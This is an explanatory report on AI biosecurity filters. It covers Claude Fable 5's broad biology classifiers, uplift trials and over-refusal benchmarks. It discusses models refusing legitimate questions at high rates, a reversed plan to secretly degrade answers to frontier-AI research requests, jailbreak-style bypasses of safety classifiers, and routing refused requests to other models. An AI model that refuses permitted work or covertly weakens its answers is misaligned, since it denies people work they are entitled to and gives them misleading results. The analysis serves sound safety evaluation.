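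Clarivate wants vendors, libraries and researchers to agree on standards for such filters, and to press cloud providers for more flexibility. Clarivate (2026) announced a working group of up to 15 library and academic professionals, which would meet monthly from April 2026 and discuss safeguards among other subjects. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* (2026), Tay, the librarian who publicised the fault, described chatbot moderation as creeping into library search and wrote that he was not yet sure how serious the problem was.

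## Claude Fable 5 and its block on biology questions

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, accepted a high rate of false refusals in advance and told users to expect it, whereas Clarivate called its library filter over-sensitive only after librarians had complained. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, with classifiers that stopped nearly every biology question from reaching the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and users saw a notice about the switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

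On the same day, a small group of organisations that defend critical software got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's filters had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, placed Mythos 5 below the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

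Legitimate biology is also hard to distinguish from dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A skilled attacker can describe dangerous work in the same terms as legitimate research, so a filter that blocks only obviously malicious requests will miss the attackers who matter most.

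Anthropic considered holding Fable back until it had a more precise filter, which it says would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists lost almost nothing from the broad block compared with that delay, because they would have had Opus 4.8 either way, and everyone else got the better model sooner.

This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that the filter had to be so broad. Anthropic had a much more precise one within two months. The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) notes that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

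The fallback also changes how much harm a false refusal does. A pupil asking about natural selection loses very little, because Opus 4.8 can explain it well, but a scientist designing a protein may lose a lot, because Fable is much better at that kind of work. The loss of knowledge therefore falls mainly on professional researchers, whose questions are also the ones that worry Anthropic. Software developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface are worse off than app users, since they get only a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

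### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic builds these filters from a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The process has four steps.

1. Staff write rules that describe which content the filter should block and which it should allow, and experts inside and outside the company comment on them.
2. The team develops training examples that fit the rules, largely by having a language model write them.
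3. It trains a smaller model on the examples to tell the two kinds of content apart.
4. It tests whether the classifier still catches harmful requests, including disguised ones, and how many harmless requests it stops. Then it revises the rules and repeats the process.

Real requests for help with weapons are rare, and this method spares the company from collecting thousands of them. The company can also change the filter fairly quickly by writing new rules and using them to produce new examples. But the classifier learns only the distinctions that the rules and examples contain. If developers mark most of biology as off limits, they train the classifier to block even a question about giraffes.

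Anthropic's earlier research suggests that the method doesn't have to produce many false refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters aimed at weapons rather than at a whole science. In a large set of artificially generated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of ordinary conversations, they raised the share of refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier prototype had resisted attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests. Fable's high rate of false refusals therefore came mostly from how broadly and cautiously Anthropic chose to filter.

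### The safety margin

Part of that caution was what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that Fable's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier scores 10,000 biology requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look. Sixty of the requests come from people who mean harm.

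| Score | Typical request | Requests | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | A bread recipe that mentions yeast | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 to 49 | How natural selection works | 8,000 | 2 |
| 50 and above | How to alter the outer shell of a virus | 1,000 | 58 |

With a threshold of 50, the filter blocks 1,000 requests and misses two harmful ones disguised as coursework. Lowering the threshold to 10 adds a safety margin, which consists of the requests that score between 10 and 49. The filter then catches both harmful requests, but it also blocks 7,998 more legitimate ones, or about 4,000 for each additional harmful request caught.

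The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly safer might lower its score from 60 to 45, which would be enough to get an answer if there were no margin. Because of the margin, the attacker has to make the request look innocent.

Whether stopping one harmful request justifies 4,000 false refusals depends on how much Fable's answers would have added to Opus's, because Opus answers the requests that Fable blocks. Most of the 4,000 harmless requests get a slightly weaker explanation from Opus, but the attacker gets an answer too, unless Opus's own safeguards intervene. The false refusals are therefore justified only if Fable would have given the attacker something dangerous that Opus could not.

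In the example, 942 of the 1,000 requests that score 50 or above are legitimate, and many come from people such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. Because it deliberately includes dual-use research in that scope, it counts blocking a vaccine researcher as a correct result. The false positive rate can therefore fall without helping the researchers who lose most from the blocks.

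### What the block stopped

In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as biology and chemistry, and it is a poor measure of how often the classifiers block people who work on those subjects. It could also fall even if the filter doesn't improve, because biologists who learn that Fable won't answer them will stop asking.

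A small test from June 2026 with no named author, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a better idea of what happened to biology questions. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test set, 15 in each of eight subjects, and put them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered them all. Fable's filter blocked 43:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
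| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included what happens to a giraffe population when a change in the environment favours the tallest. They also included an elementary physical chemistry question about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components.

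With 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one the tester emphasizes, with school biology blocked more often than virology, about one time in ten. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the filter blocking all 15 school biology questions. If they are typical, a filter that blocks fewer than four-fifths of such questions would be unlikely to block every one. When the filter intervened, the script that sent the questions got no answer from Opus, only an error saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, which could alarm a biology pupil.

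Security specialists had similar trouble. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes complaints in the first days after the launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM found that Fable ended a conversation over a request for help reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a longtime security specialist, found that asking for "secure code", which is ordinary good practice for any programmer, was enough to trigger a fallback. He suspected that the filter depended heavily on keywords.

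Keywords can't be the whole explanation, since all 15 computer security questions in the June test went through. In security, the filter may have reacted more to requests for practical work than to textbook questions, a distinction it failed to make in biology. Suiche was also fairly sympathetic, and thought it better to block too much at first and loosen the filter later than to start too loosely and lose control. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, likewise called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would tune them.

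### A restriction that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable for frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models, and at first it hid this from the people affected. According to the original system card, reproduced in Willison (2026), when the safeguards detected such a request, Fable would still give what looked like a normal answer, but Anthropic would make the model less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

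The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it worried that Fable might speed up developers whose models posed similar risks without comparable safeguards. Many researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Goldman quotes several others who thought the company was protecting its lead. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried.

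Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests already did. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison thought it should have dropped the restriction as well as the secrecy.

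Silent degradation would have produced fewer false refusals, but each would have done more damage to the user's understanding. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable how to train a model across many machines. If Fable visibly declines, the student can ask Opus or a colleague. If Fable deliberately gives a poor answer, the student may build on it, find that the method performs badly, wrongly blame the method, and pass that false belief on to others.

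The doubt also affects users whose answers Anthropic hasn't weakened. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, Anthropic weakens the answers to three, in line with its estimate, and the model answers 300 others poorly because of ordinary mistakes. Once users know about the policy, anyone doing related work who gets a poor answer has some reason to suspect sabotage and no way to check.

Secretly degrading answers could hinder someone trying to build a weapon. An attacker who sees a block knows to rephrase the request, while one who gets useless instructions could waste months on them. But a misclassified vaccine researcher would get the same instructions. With a filter as broad as the one Anthropic used for biology in June, this approach would have given bad answers to many students and patients, some of whom might have acted on them.

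Even a visible fallback can go unnoticed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Researchers measuring Fable's performance had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus. Those who didn't know to look could have attributed Opus's mistakes to Fable.

### A stricter cybersecurity filter

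Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Before Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

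According to Anthropic, the bypass had given attackers very little, since several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, blocking the technique in Fable prevented almost no harm directly, while programmers had more harmless requests refused. The new filter may still have been worthwhile if the same trick could have been developed into something more serious, and it also helped to get the model back to its users. Both benefits would hold even if the blocked answers themselves weren't dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless requests the new filter stopped.

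One reported bypass contributed to both models going offline for more than two weeks, while thousands of blocked biology questions led to complaints on social media. A company in that position has good reason to err towards blocking, even where its own tests find little danger.

### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise biology filter. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now expect Fable to explain lab results and symptoms, teach ordinary biology and give doctors more help with clinical work. Questions that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology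 research or drug development.

This was a large improvement for most people with a biology question. The announcement gives no matching figure for requests the new classifier missed, so it is harder to judge whether the change made Fable less safe. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

The missing figure matters because fallbacks could fall by 85% whether or not the filter still blocks the disguised requests. In the earlier example, the filter blocked 9,000 of the 10,000 requests with the threshold at 10, so an 85% cut would leave 1,350 blocked. If those include all 1,000 requests that originally scored 50 or above, only 350 of the 8,000 in the safety margin remain blocked. The two disguised requests may be among those 350, if the new classifier has learned to recognise them. The revision would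 then let 7,650 legitimate requests through without reducing safety. But if the classifier can't tell the disguised requests from real coursework, it will very probably let both through.

Anthropic says the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which would reduce both kinds of error. It also says the boundary had moved to allow more questions, which on its own would increase the number of missed requests.

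Anthropic could settle much of this by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publishing the share each one caught. An attacker would learn little from a single overall percentage. The company had already published a figure of this kind in June to show that its cybersecurity filter stopped the reported bypass.

It is also unclear what the 85% refers to. In August, Anthropic presented it as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, gives the same figure as the fall in how often the filters fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is accurate, total fallbacks may have fallen by less, since researchers' questions were still going to Opus.

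### The position for Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 kept the August biology filter but loosened the one for cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. It still wouldn't write code to exploit them. In June, the Amazon researchers had mainly got Fable to find vulnerabilities.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, its filters stopped 55% fewer requests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic maintains that the protection is no weaker. The change may be small for biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers Fable 5.2, says the biology classifier was last updated on 6 August. It still warns that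 a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and drug design will fall back to Opus 5, and advises against using Fable for professional research. Scientists who want the model's full abilities in biology have to apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

According to the help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a block can also affect people who never asked about biology. A historian could trigger one by uploading a paper on the 1918 influenza pandemic. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the filter again.

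When customers pay by the amount of text processed, Anthropic charges them for biology requests even if the filter blocks the request before Fable writes anything. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and Anthropic justifies its choice of which subjects to charge for by their low rates of false positives. Its definition of a false positive doesn't include a toxicologist whose legitimate question is blocked, and that toxicologist can pay once for the refusal and again for the answer from Opus.

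## Whether AI help with biology is dangerous enough to block

Anthropic blocked most biology requests on Fable 5 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a skilled attacker. Such a filter prevents harm only if the model's help would have made a difference, which researchers try to measure in uplift trials.

### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with AI help than with the other means available to them. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to two groups that do the same task, one using only the internet and the other using both the internet and AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI probably caused the difference. Ideally, graders don't know which group produced the results.

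"Uplift" on its own is vague, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which AI system they tested, on whom, for what outcome and against what alternative. Any of these can change the result. A model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments will not help much, but a later model might. A complete beginner may not notice the model's mistakes, while a professor may not need its help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies.

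In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. An expert-sounding answer is therefore poor evidence by itself that a model helps non-experts plan better attacks.

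### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA into a given design, and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy.

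Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. The 77 in the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could add without that filtering.

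Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The AI group showed signs of doing better on individual steps. In that group, 69% completed the cell culture task, against 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in completion rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

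The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect on the core tasks because so few participants finished them. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect its designers had planned for, but it can't rule out a doubling of the odds.

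How people used the models partly explains why they didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

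### Novices at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered biology questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with AI. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long coding or design task each, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

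AI had a large effect, raising overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is higher because it is a ratio of odds.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

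The comparison with experts favored the novices using AI models, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts still scored higher on a test of molecular biology methods, at 32.5% to 25.3%. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology design task, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone was given the key paper for this task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this turned a search problem into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of the AI's value on the other tasks lay in finding the right material, which fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard. But the result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help with the task.

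The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use, but the figure is weak evidence for that. The researchers inferred it from notes that participants wrote after each task. The suggested topics for these notes included moments when the model had been unhelpful, but none was specifically about refusals. Someone who hit a refusal and switched to another of the available models might never have mentioned it. Safeguards may also treat exam questions differently from a request for a weapon. The figure does suggest that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely got in a beginner's way, which a biology teacher would count in their favour.

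### How both results can be right

A person can know why a cell culture died and still be unable to keep one alive. In an invented example, a project needs both a sound plan and competent laboratory work. Novices with only the internet get the plan right 20% of the time, and novices with AI get it right 60% of the time. Both groups succeed at the laboratory work 10% of the time, so AI triples the chance of finishing, from 2% to 6%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, one or two would finish without AI and four or five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. A computer test of the same people would clearly show the improvement in planning.

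Hong and colleagues add that experts write the questions in most biology tests, using the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a bad reply.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In their example, a 2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. The novices' poor lab technique was therefore only part of the problem, and the bad advice is becoming less of one as models improve.

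### Later models and more skilled users

The laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, has since begun another study of novices. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows, says the new study is expected to produce a rich dataset.

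Better advice may still leave a beginner a long way from a working virus. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave current models the records from 20 points in real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on the scientists' own decisions. This standard is demanding, since other choices might also have worked, but the result suggests that the models' judgement in the laboratory lags behind their knowledge.

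A bigger gap in the evidence is that both trials studied novices, whereas Anthropic justified Fable's broad filter mainly by the danger from well-resourced people who already know biology. METR points out that the laboratory trial addressed a single threat, and that trials of expert teams will be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and there is no settled measure of success for novel research. So neither the 5.2% a critic might cite nor the 4.16 a defender might cite establishes whether Fable's filter was needed.

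Companies have to decide before such trials exist. In one post, METR recommends that they develop safeguards early, because a good classifier takes months to build and customer use helps reduce its false refusals. But METR also argues in the same post that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the model's safeguards later. This favours a narrower filter at launch, unless the worst outcome is so bad that even a few months of added risk is too much, as might well be true of an engineered pandemic.

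Even a large uplift would not raise the danger in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. These are opinions, and forecasters had overestimated how many people in the laboratory trial's AI group would finish, expecting 27%. But it makes sense that the danger would rise less than the uplift, because most people who could make a virus don't want to release one.

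### Five cases from Anthropic's own records

Trials measure what people can do with AI, but not who is trying to do it. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence on that, describing five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development.

| Research | What happened with Claude |
|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus so that it spreads more easily and evades immunity | The classifier blocked a grant application; the platform's developer built a way to send refused requests to other companies' models |
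| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The classifiers confined the researcher to two older, weaker models |
| How pox viruses disable immune defences | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing venom molecules and generating improved versions | The work went ahead largely unblocked |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | The work went ahead largely unblocked |

The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic does not know whether any of them meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Work on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people design vaccines or spot a natural outbreak early. The venom project explicitly aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants.

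Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who once oversaw a review of American biosecurity, told The New York Times that the findings were real-world evidence for the fear that bad actors are covertly trying to use advanced AI. The use was clearly covert, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, so even a cancer researcher there would have to disguise their location to use it. The plan to do the chikungunya work at a military research institute is harder to explain innocently, as is the toxin researcher's instruction to Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. But secrecy is common in all kinds of military research, including defensive research.

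Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The report doesn't give the number with that potential.

Asking the scientists might not show what their work is for either, because they could answer honestly and still be helping to build a weapon. The report gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

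### Refusals that nobody can classify

Blocking the chikungunya grant was a false refusal if the work would have led to a vaccine rather than a weapon, and correct otherwise. Anthropic could not determine which was the case even after investigating the accounts, the platform and the institution behind the request, and a classifier usually has much less information than that.

Developers can avoid having to judge purpose by judging content instead, as Anthropic does when it counts false positives. They can then count the filter's errors, but the count measures how well the filter follows the company's rules, not whether those rules stop more attackers than vaccine researchers.

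One could also judge a refusal by its consequences. Blocking a real attacker achieves nothing if the attacker quickly gets an equally good answer elsewhere, while blocking an honest scientist may do a great deal of damage. Unlike content labels, uplift trials provide evidence about these consequences.

When the legitimacy of a dual-use research request depends on its purpose, a filter's error rate should be reported as a range. Suppose reviewers examine 100 blocked requests and find 50 clearly legitimate, 10 clearly harmful and 40 that they cannot decide. Between 50% and 90% of the blocks were then false refusals. Reporting only one end of that range would hide the undecided requests, which people argue about most.

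Anthropic similarly concludes from the venom and toxin cases that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and therefore that none can allow every beneficial use and block every harmful one. The company wants to rely more on information about users' accounts and institutions. This would help distinguish a hospital from a front company, though Biopreparat shows that an institution's stated purpose can be very misleading.

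### Whether a substitute does the job

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The question was about clinical metagenomics, in which laboratories sequence all the DNA in a patient's sample to find out which microbes are there. Most of that DNA is human, which makes the microbes harder to detect, so some laboratories first break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, and then destroy the released DNA. Quick asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in salty conditions.

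Opus 5.5 refused, but four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their seven reports between 60% and 85%, and gave 75% to one from Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous model. He rated every report's factual accuracy as high. DeepSeek's cheapest report cost four cents.

Refusing this question almost certainly prevented no harm, since even Anthropic's earlier model would answer it. The test is much weaker evidence of how the models rank. It used only one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. The post doesn't say whether he knew which model had written each answer when he graded it. DeepSeek scored 60% at one effort setting and 85% at a higher one, a wider gap than any between the models at the same setting. The task was also to summarize published papers, which many models now do well.

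An anonymous biologist argues in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that restrictions would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year, because Chinese models can serve as substitutes. The chikungunya case lends this some support, since the platform's developer sent the requests elsewhere when Claude refused them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, use the term "safeguard arbitrage" for the way a patient user can exploit differences in what models refuse by taking refused requests to another model. They want developers to agree on a common minimum, but a developer's filter doesn't bind anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

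Defenders of filters can reply that a substitute model may answer easy questions but be unable to do harder work. Models that all summarise papers competently can differ widely on more difficult tasks. On the laboratory decisions that Reilly and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18% of the criteria, less than half the score of the two leaders. The five models they compared included none of the open-weight models from Quick's test, so the result doesn't show how far those lag behind. It does show that a model's performance on an easy question is a poor guide to how much a stronger model would add on a hard one.

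The bird flu case is the best real example for defenders of the filters. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked that kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and well below what a better model would have given. This estimate supports the company's own filter, and nobody outside can check it against the messages. It is still plausible, because models in 2025 often gave novices bad advice in the laboratory.

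Existing uplift trials don't measure how much more a restricted model helps than an open-weight one, because their control groups had no AI. An attacker whom Claude refuses can still use an open-weight model. To estimate what one company's filter prevents, researchers should give one group the best open-weight model and another the best restricted model with its filter off. If the groups did equally well, the filter would be withholding very little from anyone prepared to switch models, even if both groups far outperformed people with only a search engine.

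A delay of less than a year could still be valuable. Suppose that in January a restricted model becomes able to help a trained biologist solve a dangerous technical problem, and in October an open-weight model can do the same. During those nine months, a filter on the restricted model may prevent serious harm and gives health agencies time to prepare. But a vaccine researcher who has the same problem can't get equally good help from another model. After October, the filter stops only people who don't look for a substitute.

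## Measuring refusals of legitimate biology questions

Quick's question about saponin produced one refusal, which a specialist could see was a mistake. To find out how often models make such mistakes, researchers send them a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, and count the refusals. Someone has to decide beforehand which prompts deserve an answer and afterwards which replies were refusals. Either decision can move a model from near the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

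### From 250 prompts to 80,000

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing a few words so that killing a Python process became killing a person. The researchers classified every reply by hand. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. A model from the French company Mistral refused fewer than 1% and would have ranked first on the safe prompts alone, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

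Within a year the best models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. Models seldom refuse ordinary prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated borderline ones for *OR-Bench*. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results really were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones. The researchers added 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

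Among 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts. The January 2024 version refused 13% of them, but only 62% of the harmful prompts.

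Models still varied a good deal in how many more harmless prompts they refused when they refused more harmful ones. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. The same instruction made Mistral Large refuse about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

Refusal rates on the hard prompts are weak evidence of how often models refuse in everyday use, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that several leading models had already refused. This selection may also have concentrated labelling mistakes in the hard set. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that passed the vote, or about 1,400, were in fact harmful. Models refuse harmful prompts more often, so a fair number of these could be among the thousand hard ones, where each correct refusal counts as an error.

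### One task, three levels of risk

General benchmarks contain little that is relevant to a working biologist. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein research. The prompts in a set describe the same kind of work but differ in the biological risk of the target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target protein. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates as a dangerous agent in the dual-use version. If a model refuses only the dual-use version, the target must be the reason, since the task is the same.

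In May 2026 the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models and had three other models classify the replies. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

A high rate could mean that a model recognises danger or that it refuses nearly everything. To tell these apart, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on risky prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

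A model that refuses every risky prompt and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does a model that refuses nothing. Here are two invented models, each given 100 risky and 100 benign prompts:

| | Risky prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 85 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Model B | 80 | 5 | 42.5% | 0.75 |

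Model A refuses more than twice as often, but its refusals barely depend on whether the prompt is risky.

Some of the real models look much like these two.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.68 |
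| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
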